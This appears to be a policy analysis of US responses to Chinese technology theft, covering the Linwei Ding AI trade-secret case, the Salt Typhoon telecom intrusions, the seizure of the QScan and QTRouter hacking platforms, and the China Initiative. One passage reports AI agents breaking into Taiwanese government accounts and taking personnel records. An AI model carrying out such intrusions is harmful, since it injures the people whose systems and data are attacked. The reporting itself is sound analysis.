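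Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that Ding had not disclosed any secrets. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) explains that he read the law as requiring neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that a benefit to a government could be strategic or reputational as well as economic. But helping China as a country would not be enough, and Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the government rather than profit from an opportunity it offered.

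At the trial in January 2026, the defence mainly disputed that the documents were trade secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files. Some had no confidentiality label, and Google had already published some of the technology in patents. Prosecutors pointed out that Google guarded its buildings, logged network activity and trained its staff in confidentiality. They also matched the uploads to Ding's business activities, arguing that he copied more documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

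The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In June Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. An AI company whose weights were stolen would face the same defence about reasonable measures, and would be in a stronger position if only a few employees could copy the weights.

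### Why the judge rejected the espionage verdicts

Prosecutors had four main pieces of evidence that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government:

| Evidence | Date | Connection to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to work with two state-controlled bodies on an AI supercomputer and custom chips | From about September 2023 | Possible partners or customers |
| Slides for investors | 17 November 2023 | Cited national policies that encourage AI development |
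| Application to a Shanghai talent programme | December 2023 | Promised "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level" |
| Internal Zhisuan memo | 14 December 2023 | Named government agencies and universities as future customers |

All of this evidence dates from months after the thefts. The indictment placed every count between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, so prosecutors had to show what Ding intended during that period. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring from his dealings with state bodies the following November, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

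To close the gap, prosecutors pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. He had applied to the talent programme by then or was about to. They argued that the uploads and the download were two instances of the same crime. Chhabria doubted that "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be a new theft. He also told prosecutors in June that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported.

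Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. His ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), gives reasons beyond the timing. He found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria had held in 2025 that the crime does not require disclosure to a government, but a plan to disclose the secrets would have been good evidence of intent, and prosecutors had not shown one.

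### Was the acquittal right?

A judge may overturn a conviction for lack of evidence only if no rational jury could have convicted. Prosecutors had a serious argument that a rational jury could convict Ding. Thieves seldom write down their motives, so jurors often have to infer them from later conduct, and Ding later sought state partners. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that Ding could have planned this as early as May 2022. China's government had called for more high-performance AI computing in 2017, so anyone planning to build it there could expect official interest. Section 1831 also covers a thief who merely knows that a government will benefit.

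Chhabria's view is more convincing on this evidence. Ding was working with Rongshu during most of the uploads and founded Zhisuan only at the end. He looked for government customers in the autumn, but he may not have had them in mind the previous year. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and such a theft is less likely to have been part of a settled long-term plan. If knowing that Beijing encourages AI were enough to prove economic espionage, nearly every theft for a Chinese AI company would qualify, and the separate crime of trade secret theft would have little purpose in such cases.

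Prosecutors might have done better by also charging Ding with possessing the secrets in December 2023, since Section 1831 covers knowingly possessing stolen secrets. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said that "a few sentences" at trial could have fixed the problem. But the judge might still have concluded that Ding wanted to get money from the Chinese government, not to benefit it.

The same difficulty could arise with model weights. An engineer might copy them to start a company, then sell access to the Chinese military a year later. Prosecutors could easily prove the theft but still fail to prove espionage.

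### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The reported fine is $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) but $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

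The acquittal alone does not explain such a short sentence, because each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years. Other insiders have received much longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, pleaded guilty to a single count of trade secret theft and received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. He transferred more than 3,600 files, and the secrets he stole included technology for detecting missile launches, which a judge could reasonably treat as more dangerous than data centre designs. Ding's lawyers also stressed that he never used, transferred or tried to sell what he took.

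A year in prison may not deter an engineer who expects to become rich from a stolen model. Ding also lost his job, and the sanctions on Zhisuan and its backers followed in October. But an engineer who reached China before anyone noticed the theft would probably avoid prison.

Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, because an appeals court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. When Chhabria issued the acquittal, the Justice Department did not say whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

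### Proving benefit to a foreign government

Xu Yanjun was an MSS officer whose own files and messages documented his work, so jurors could tell which government he was helping. Insiders who hope to start a business usually leave no records like these, because they may have no contact with an intelligence officer.

Other prosecutions have struggled to prove the foreign connection or ended without a verdict. In February 2026 John Rogers, a former adviser to the Federal Reserve, was acquitted in Washington of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese intelligence but convicted of making a false statement to investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. Sidley's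 *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that the case was dropped "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the charges again.

Prosecutors did better against Huawei with charges that did not require proof that the company had helped Beijing. On 24 November 2026, a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of defrauding banks, among other crimes. It acquitted the company of the most serious charge, racketeering conspiracy (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). As in the Ding case, the theft charges succeeded but the broader accusation failed. Huawei could have to pay billions of dollars when it is sentenced in September 2027, but it plans to appeal.

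### The China Initiative

The Justice Department had already learned that such cases can go badly when it treats a connection to China as evidence of wrongdoing. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative to prioritize prosecuting Chinese espionage and trade secret theft. He announced it on the same day as the charges against Fujian Jinhua. The department also counted the APT10 and Equifax indictments and Xu's conviction among the initiative's results.

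The programme soon spread to university scientists. Prosecutors charged most of them with fraud or false statements rather than theft, for failing to tell American funding agencies or universities about Chinese jobs and grants. The first case to reach trial was against Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him. Varlan found that the rules Hu faced were confusing and that he had not set out to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

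Prosecutors dropped other cases before trial. In July 2021 they dropped charges against several visiting researchers accused of hiding links to the Chinese military, and in January 2022 they dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in China's Thousand Talents programme.

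In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a count of 77 cases under the Initiative. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate is a poor measure of the programme, because many defendants were hackers and others in China whom nobody could arrest. The small share of espionage and trade secret cases is stronger evidence against the programme, since it was meant to address those crimes.

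In the same count, nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Civil rights groups and many scientists called this ethnic profiling. The figure alone does not prove it, because Chinese agencies often recruit people with family or professional ties to China. A fair test would compare how prosecutors treated scientists of other backgrounds who had left similar information off their forms. But the academic cases make the accusation more credible, because prosecutors used criminal law against paperwork failures that universities could have handled.

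Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to the country. A year later, the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which tries to keep sensitive technology from any hostile state (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*).

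Ding's case also raised the suspicion of unequal treatment by the department. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved. His later rulings suggest that this concern applied more to the espionage charges than to the theft, which he found well proven. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's lawyers' claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

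## Salt Typhoon and the calls to retaliate with cyberattacks

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that broke into most of the largest American telephone and internet companies and spied on senior politicians, including Donald Trump. It mostly sought political intelligence, which US officials have long considered normal for governments to steal. But the intrusions were so extensive that Trump's incoming national security adviser called for the United States to "start going on offense". The case is therefore a good test of how far Washington will go in retaliating, even though the hackers were not stealing technology for Chinese companies.

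### What the hackers reached

Salt Typhoon has been active since at least 2019, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025), and Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links it to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The press first reported the telecom intrusions in September 2024. *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks* (Tarabay, 2025) reported that at least nine American telecom companies were affected. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) names AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream among hundreds of companies that the group entered. The group also entered the network of one state's Army National Guard, and the FBI said in August 2025 that the hackers had been active in about 80 countries.

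The hackers obtained or sought three kinds of information, which Lawfare describes:

- **Call records.** These list who phoned whom, when and for how long. They don't contain what anyone said, but they can reveal whom a politician relies on for advice.
- **Calls and texts.** The hackers collected audio and unencrypted messages from a small number of people in government and politics. They targeted the phones of Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, during the 2024 election campaign.
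- **Wiretap systems.** American law requires phone companies to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can listen in. A hacker inside those systems might learn whom the FBI was monitoring, including suspected Chinese spies.

T-Mobile largely escaped because it noticed the intruders early. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of the machine the hackers were using. About a year after the discovery, Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* found no indication that other affected companies had fully dealt with the intrusion.

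The data known to have been stolen was useful to a government but would have been of little use to a competitor of AT&T. Under the American rule, that makes the theft traditional espionage, like the theft of federal personnel records. A mild response to Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to commercial theft. However, the victims included the next president and vice-president, who had personal as well as official reasons to want a harsh response.

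### The response, measure by measure

| Date | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules that phone companies have a legal duty to secure their networks | The FCC reversed it in November 2025 |
| 17 January 2025 | The Treasury sanctions Sichuan Juxinhe, a company it ties to Salt Typhoon, and Yin Kecheng, a hacker it ties to a different breach | Any American assets frozen |
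| April 2025 | The FBI asks the public for information about the group and advertises a reward of up to $10 million | No publicly known arrest |
| August 2025 | Agencies from 13 countries publish a joint advisory on the hackers' methods | Network owners can use it to look for intruders |
| December 2025 | The Financial Times reports that Washington has halted plans to sanction the MSS | No sanctions on the ministry appear to have followed |

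The Treasury acted three days before Joe Biden left office. It said that Sichuan Juxinhe was directly involved in the telecom intrusions and that the MSS had strong ties with the company. Yin, whom it called an MSS affiliate, was involved in a hack of the Treasury itself. The hackers opened thousands of files on hundreds of computers, including some that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen used.

The Treasury sanctioned Yin under Barack Obama's 2015 hacking order, which Biden had just widened, for helping to gain unauthorised access to American computers. It did not have to show that he took trade secrets or wanted to help a company. It sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe for compromising critical infrastructure. After a theft of model weights, the Treasury could sanction those involved for unauthorised access without first settling whether China's purpose was commercial or military, as long as the intrusion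 posed a significant threat.

Such sanctions were routine by then. In the previous ten months, the Treasury Department had sanctioned three other Chinese companies over hacking, including Integrity Technology Group, which it tied to a group called Flax Typhoon.

The State Department offers the $10 million reward often attributed to the FBI. It covers anyone who hacks American critical infrastructure for a foreign government, and it existed before Salt Typhoon became public. The August advisory named Sichuan Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies as suppliers to the PLA and Chinese intelligence. More countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed it than many joint accusations, but it was mostly technical advice and announced no penalties.

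The FCC's ruling was the only one of these measures that would have imposed requirements on the phone companies. The commission based it on the wiretap law, reasoning that the law's requirement to give investigators access also obliged companies to keep everyone else out. Under new leadership, the commission decided that this misread the law and that the companies were already improving their security voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner, who called the intrusion "the worst telecom hack in our nation's history", joined Senator Ted Cruz in September 2026 to propose a bill that would create voluntary standards and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

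### The sanctions on the MSS

The Financial Times reported on 3 December 2025 that the Trump administration had stopped preparing sanctions on the MSS over Salt Typhoon, to avoid upsetting that October's trade truce. Its sources, several American officials and other people familiar with the decision, also said that the administration would not introduce major new export controls against China.

Many other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating the Financial Times. Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the report. The Treasury declined to comment to Axios (*How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, 2025). An American official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", a statement that did not deny the report. The report also fits what happened in 2018, when the Treasury held back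 sanctions over APT10 during trade talks. It is probably accurate, although the public evidence comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

The United States had sanctioned foreign intelligence services over hacking before. In December 2016, Obama used an amended version of the same 2015 order to sanction two Russian agencies, the FSB and the GRU, for interfering in the American election. Sanctions on the MSS would have been largely symbolic, because an intelligence service keeps few assets in its own name in American banks. The decision is more significant because the administration reportedly gave up even a symbolic penalty.

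Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that previous administrations had also softened their approach to China during economic negotiations, and that it would be "unfortunate" if this softening were more than a short-term tactic. Just Security objected that Washington cannot expect Asian allies, which have less leverage over Beijing, to confront Chinese hackers if it will not accept any economic cost itself.

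Axios also wrote that the administration had yet to respond publicly to Salt Typhoon. The administration had issued the August advisory, but it had not imposed penalties. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese hackers and police officers over other hacking campaigns. Apostol's *12 Chinese Nationals Charged by US Justice Department* lists Yin among those charged.

### What "going on offense" would mean

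The best-known call for retaliation came from Mike Waltz, a Republican congressman from Florida whom Trump had chosen as national security adviser. In a television interview on 15 December 2024, Waltz said the United States had spent years trying to improve its defences and now had to impose "higher costs and consequences" on the governments and private hackers who spied on it. He said Trump and Marco Rubio, the senator who would become secretary of state, agreed about making the other side "knock this off", according to NTD's *US Needs to Go on Cyber Offense, Says Waltz*. Waltz also wanted American technology companies to help.

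Waltz did not say what the United States should attack. Republic World (2024) noted that he gave no specific plan for Salt Typhoon. When the interviewer asked about the group, he turned to Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, which American officials believe has broken into power, water and transport systems to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. "Going on offense" could mean wiping the hackers' servers, stealing and publishing the MSS's files, or planting malware in Chinese power stations. These carry very different risks. Waltz left the post in May 2025.

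Congress has supported offensive operations. It had already authorised the Defense Department to act against hostile states in cyberspace, and the December 2025 defence bill included millions of dollars for US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to expand its operations.

The White House stated its own intentions in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published on 6 March 2026. The strategy promises to use "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations", not to limit responses to cyberspace, and to secure the AI models behind American leadership in AI. It cites operations against Iran's nuclear sites and against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela as evidence of American resolve, but does not name China.

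The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found the strategy's tone more aggressive than before but noted that the promised action plan did not accompany it. It also noted that the last four administrations had answered cyberattacks with sanctions and indictments. A few pages of general aims are poor evidence that this administration will do otherwise, especially since it had been so cautious towards China three months earlier.

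In August 2026 Trump went further and allowed government agencies to hire vetted private companies to spy on and disrupt foreign networks. According to SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026), each company must post $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract, and no operation may cause death or serious injury or amount to an armed attack under international law. Companies may target only international criminal groups that are not directly linked to foreign governments, so the programme does not allow retaliation against the MSS.

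That exclusion may be hard to apply, because Chinese contractors often work both for the state and for themselves. A company hired to disrupt a criminal gang could unknowingly attack a supplier to Chinese intelligence. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution.

### The objections to retaliating

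The United States spies in the same way. In June 2013 Edward Snowden told the South China Morning Post that the NSA had hacked Chinese mobile phone companies to collect text messages, which is very close to what Salt Typhoon did. Trump's remarks about American hacking make the parallel harder to deny. If Washington treated the hacking of phone companies as grounds for a destructive counterattack, Beijing could claim the same right. This objection is much weaker against retaliation for commercial theft, which American agencies say they do not commit.

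A counterattack could also start a cycle of retaliation that neither government wants. If officials are right that Volt Typhoon broke into American utilities to prepare for sabotage, China could already respond by disrupting them. Waltz replies that China is already escalating its attacks while the United States only adds defenses. He has a point, since years of restraint did not prevent Salt Typhoon. That is a reason to respond more harshly in some way, but he did not explain why a cyberattack would make the hackers' superiors back down instead of retaliating.

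Retaliation also requires confidence about who was responsible, and AI may make that harder to establish. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm that found the attack could not determine which model the agents ran on. Lee argues that investigators lose a source of evidence because Chinese AI developers, unlike some American ones, don't report criminal use of their models.

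The best-supported objection to retaliating is that American networks remain easy to hack. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government was warned four years ago that weak telecom security had created a "perilous" situation. Since the hack, the FCC has withdrawn its ruling, and by December 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost more than a third of its staff in a year. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* warns that such cuts may weaken basic defences while the government plans more offensive operations.

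Even known weaknesses have persisted. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That doesn't prove that the company helped, because internet traffic crosses many networks, but American officials could fix these weaknesses with no risk of escalation.

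### A middle course: seizing QScan and QTRouter

The United States can also disable hackers' tools without launching a counterattack. In a case separate from Salt Typhoon, the Justice Department (2026) announced on 26 August 2026 that it had seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, with the approval of a federal court in California. A group called QTFY had built the platforms. Its members worked for a company in Nanjing whose customers included the MSS and the PLA.

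The Hacker News (2026) describes how the two platforms worked together:

1. QScan sent scanning jobs to a pool of rented servers, mostly outside China. They searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and for weaknesses in the networks of intended victims.
2. It automatically infected the devices it could break into and added them to QTRouter's network.
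3. A hacker using QTRouter sent traffic through a chain of infected devices, rented servers and commercial proxy services. The last device could be near the victim, so that the attack seemed to come from a local household.

On one day in 2024, part of the system handled more than two million scanning and break-in tasks, according to The Bureau. The FBI found that QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*).

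Both platforms depended on a handful of domains hard-coded into their software. QScan used them to assign jobs and collect results, and QTRouter used them to check that its users were authorised. Once the FBI controlled the domains, neither program could reach its servers and both stopped working, without investigators having to arrest anyone or attack a computer in China.

The operators now have to set up new domains, rewrite the software and distribute it to their customers. They may also have to infect many of the devices again. American agencies published the hackers' methods on the same day, which gives potential victims a chance to block them. But the group keeps its programmers, its knowledge of software flaws and everything it has already stolen. The security firm Lumen, which worked with the FBI on the case for about a year, warned that simple blocking can no longer stop such networks,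 because the hackers also route traffic through proxy services that anyone can buy.

Earlier operations suggest that the effect can be temporary. The FBI wiped Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers in early 2024, but it was back by the end of the year, as Vigliarolo reported. Waltz called that "wholly unacceptable". Another operation that year took down a network of more than 200,000 devices. The network's operators tried to stop the FBI but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

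The seizure also came late, as QTFY had been active and under FBI investigation since 2018. In September 2024 the group broke into three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other organisations, according to the FBI affidavit as summarised by Free Press Journal. An operation like this could interrupt a theft of model weights only if investigators acted while the hackers were still copying the files. After that, it would make the next theft harder but would not recover the stolen model.

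The Justice Department's announcement wrongly called the Senate, NASA, the Federal Reserve and several other bodies "victims". The affidavit said only that the hackers had targeted all of them and broken into some. NASA, for instance, had already patched the flaw they tried to use. The department corrected the text two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*. Such an error is easy to correct in a press release, but it would be much more serious if it were the basis for a counterattack.

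Beijing's public reaction was mild. An embassy spokesperson accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China", and ten weeks later China extended the trade truce. One case can't establish that disruption is always safe, but the disruption let Washington act against suppliers to the MSS and the PLA when it was reportedly unwilling to sanction the MSS itself.

### Whether the United States has retaliated in secret

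No American cyberattack in response to Salt Typhoon is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none took place. Cyber Command and the NSA rarely disclose their operations, partly because the target could then close the security gap they used. China may also prefer not to admit that it has lost data or equipment. Cyber Command and the NSA took part in the QTFY operation, but the only visible result was the domain seizures.

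China does sometimes publicise American hacking. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. The MSS said the operation began in 2022, well before Salt Typhoon became public, so it looks like ordinary espionage rather than retaliation. A destructive attack on a phone network or power grid would be harder to hide than spying, and neither government nor any security firm is known to have reported one.

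The Trump administration also tends to advertise its successes, as it did with Iran and Venezuela in the March strategy. Its silence about China could mean that it has done nothing or has acted quietly to protect the truce. A secret operation could still influence the MSS if the ministry recognised who was behind it and why, but it would do little to discourage other governments that never learned of it.

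## Why the responses stayed legal and economic

The United States has responded to Chinese technology theft mainly with prosecution, blame, economic penalties and the removal of hackers' tools. In July 2020, it also ordered China to close its Houston consulate, saying this would protect American intellectual property and private information. No publicly known response has involved military force or a cyberattack on systems in China. The table gives the harshest measure Washington announced in each main case.

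| Case | What the thieves took or sought | Who they were | Harshest public US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA officers, 2014 | Reactor designs, business e-mails, passwords | Army hackers | Criminal charges, no arrests |
| Su Bin, 2014 | Data on military aircraft | Army hackers and a businessman | 46 months in prison for the businessman |
| Personnel records, 2015 | Files on federal employees | Hackers believed to work for China | None announced |
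| Xu Yanjun, 2018 | Jet engine designs | An MSS officer | 20-year sentence, cut short by a prisoner exchange |
| Section 301 case, 2018 | Technology from many industries | The Chinese government and companies | Tariffs on about $370 billion of imports a year |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Micron's memory chip designs | Former Micron employees | Entity List |
| APT10, 2018 | Companies' files, Navy personnel data | Hackers tied to the MSS | Criminal charges and joint blame |
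| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Organisations' e-mail | Hackers tied to the MSS | Joint blame; removal of malware in the US |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Call records, politicians' calls | Hackers tied to the MSS | Sanctions on a contractor |
| Linwei Ding, 2024 | Google's AI chip and data centre documents | An employee | Just under a year in prison; sanctions on his company and its backers |
| QTFY, 2026 | Access to laboratories and agencies | Contractors for the MSS and PLA | Seizure of internet domains |

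The malware removal and the domain seizure went furthest into cyberspace, but judges approved both and neither touched a computer in China.

Washington has not openly attacked Chinese systems, and it has often withheld even the sanctions it uses against Russia. An explanation for one of these choices may not explain the other.

### Espionage that the United States also practises

No treaty bans spying in peacetime, and a government that spies on others has reason to respond mildly when others spy on it.

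The theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which became public in 2015, is the best test of this explanation. Hackers took records on about 21.5 million people, including background checks for security clearances and some five million sets of fingerprints. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told senators that the files might help a foreign agency identify undercover American officers.

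That June, Clapper named China as the leading suspect in the OPM breach. He said that one had to salute the Chinese and that if American agencies had the same chance, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a minute", according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*. In January 2017 a senator asked him what the government had done about the theft, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (2019). He answered that it had mainly warned the people affected and improved OPM's security. He said it had not done more because the theft was espionage, "not an attack per se", and people who live in glass houses should not throw too many rocks.

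Clapper had used the same proverb before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 29 September 2015, four days after Obama and Xi announced their pledge. Senator Joe Manchin had asked why the United States did not retaliate for stolen fighter designs, since China's J-31 closely resembled the American F-35. The committee's chairman, John McCain, called Clapper's answer "astounding" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats*, 2016). But the government did sometimes act against such theft. In 2014, prosecutors had charged Su Bin over military aircraft data.

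The explanation that Washington held back because of its own spying fits the OPM breach well, but it fits commercial theft badly, since Washington denies committing any. Washington did punish commercial theft more than the OPM breach, with charges, tariffs and blacklists. But if its own spying had been the only thing holding it back, it could have gone much further.

### The legal threshold

International law allows different responses to different acts:

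- A state may use force in self-defence, but only against an armed attack.
- If another state breaks an international obligation in some lesser way, the victim may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling a server abroad. They must not involve force or be out of proportion to the injury, and their aim must be to make the other state stop or repair the damage, not to punish it.
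- A state may always respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. Lawyers call this retorsion.

Copying a file destroys nothing, so it is very hard to describe as an armed attack. The legal basis for countermeasures is also doubtful, because spying may not breach any international obligation and the 2015 pledge was not a treaty. But a government can bring criminal charges and impose most sanctions without showing that China broke international law. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, argues that the West has failed to punish hackers because existing law offers little guidance on hacking that does serious harm but falls short of war.

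Legal doubt has not always stopped the United States, though. It kept its 2018 tariffs after a World Trade Organization panel ruled against them. The law on hacking is also vague enough to leave room for action. Clapper and his colleagues told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2017 that countries did not agree on what counts as a use of force in cyberspace or how sovereignty applies there. If China can spy on American networks without clearly breaking the law, American agencies can enter the MSS's networks and copy or expose what they find.

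The legal explanation fits less well with the US response to North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The attackers destroyed many of the company's computers, published its files and threatened violence over a film. This gave the United States a much better legal argument for retaliating than any theft would have, but it announced only sanctions. The law did play some part, since Clapper later said that a counterattack would have had to pass through another country's infrastructure, which raised complicated legal questions. Overall, the legal explanation accounts for why nobody proposed military strikes on China over stolen industrial designs, but not for why there were no limited cyber operations.

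### Slow damage and late proof

Technology theft rarely forces a president to respond immediately. A company may lose sales years later, and nobody can say how much of the loss came from the stolen files. Estimates for a single laptop in Xu's case ranged from $50 million to $1.42 billion.

But sudden, measurable damage has not produced much tougher responses. In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread to American hospitals and to shipping and drug companies around the world, causing an estimated $10 billion of damage. The White House promised "international consequences". According to *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty* (Kaminska, 2021), these amounted to financial sanctions on five Russian entities and 19 people, in a package that also responded to election interference and other hacking. Many of the targets were already under American sanctions or criminal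 charges.

Kello proposes that governments respond to the combined effect of many intrusions instead of judging each one alone. The 2018 tariffs roughly followed this approach, since trade investigators considered more than a decade of conduct, but the penalty was still economic.

Late proof explains why prosecutions were slow better than it explains why they were mild. Hinck and Maurer mention an indictment published in 2018 that covered hacking from 2011 to 2015. But a president can act on intelligence, which often arrives much sooner than evidence fit for a jury. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony attack within a month, and Clapper named China within weeks of the OPM breach being announced. Admiral Mike Rogers, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, said that tracing attacks "is not the problem it was 10 years ago".

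Officials were sometimes unsure who was responsible for an attack. Clapper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that investigators have to establish where an attack came from, who was at the keyboard and who gave the order, and that their confidence about the OPM breach differed on each point. Who gave the order is the hardest to establish and matters most for retaliation. But the government was sure enough to publicly accuse the Chinese state in the cases of the PLA officers, APT10 and the Exchange attack, and it still did not go beyond legal and economic measures.

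### Companies with business in China

American companies that sell or manufacture in China can lose a great deal if Beijing retaliates, and they can refuse to cooperate with prosecutors. David Hickton, the prosecutor in the PLA case, had to persuade the victims to take part.

Some companies did want the government to act. The heads of US Steel and its union had asked Hickton to do so. Iranian hackers overwhelmed American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and Hinck and Maurer write that the charges of March 2016 were largely a response to the banks' demands for public action. Iran was not an important market for the banks, so they had little to lose by asking. Even when victims pushed for a response, the government chose an indictment.

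Washington's restraint after the OPM breach is even harder to explain by business interests, because the victim was the government itself, which needed no company's permission to respond. Business interests probably still influence which thefts become public cases and how hard officials press Beijing over trade.

### The fear of what would come back

The United States depends heavily on computer networks, many of them poorly protected, so it could win the first exchange with China and still lose more overall. Clapper gave this reason in 2015. *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (Garamone, 2015) reported that the government struggled to decide how to respond to the OPM attack because it was concerned about unintended consequences. In 2017, Clapper told senators that American planners try to be very precise, but that an opponent hitting back might not be.

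This fear shaped officials' decisions. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2015 that only the country's top leaders could order a retaliatory cyberattack. He cited the danger of escalation and compared the restriction to the control of nuclear weapons. Rogers warned at the same hearing that rival countries had hinted they could cripple American infrastructure, and might count on the threat to make American leaders hesitate in a regional crisis.

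Kaminska generalizes this concern, arguing that the United States is a "risk society", unusually preoccupied with the side effects of modern technology. Its leaders worry about blaming the wrong country, and about malware that spreads beyond its target or that others copy and reuse. They therefore settle for weak penalties and focus on prevention and recovery. Her study deliberately excludes espionage, but if these worries hold the United States back after destructive attacks, they should hold it back at least as much after theft.

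Part of this explanation is convincing. It also accounts for US restraint after the Sony and NotPetya attacks, which came from countries with which the United States does little trade. The cultural part is weaker, because a country that attacked Iran's nuclear sites and mounted an operation against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela is not generally averse to risk. It fits the evidence better to say that American leaders avoid fights in which the other side can do a lot of damage in the United States.

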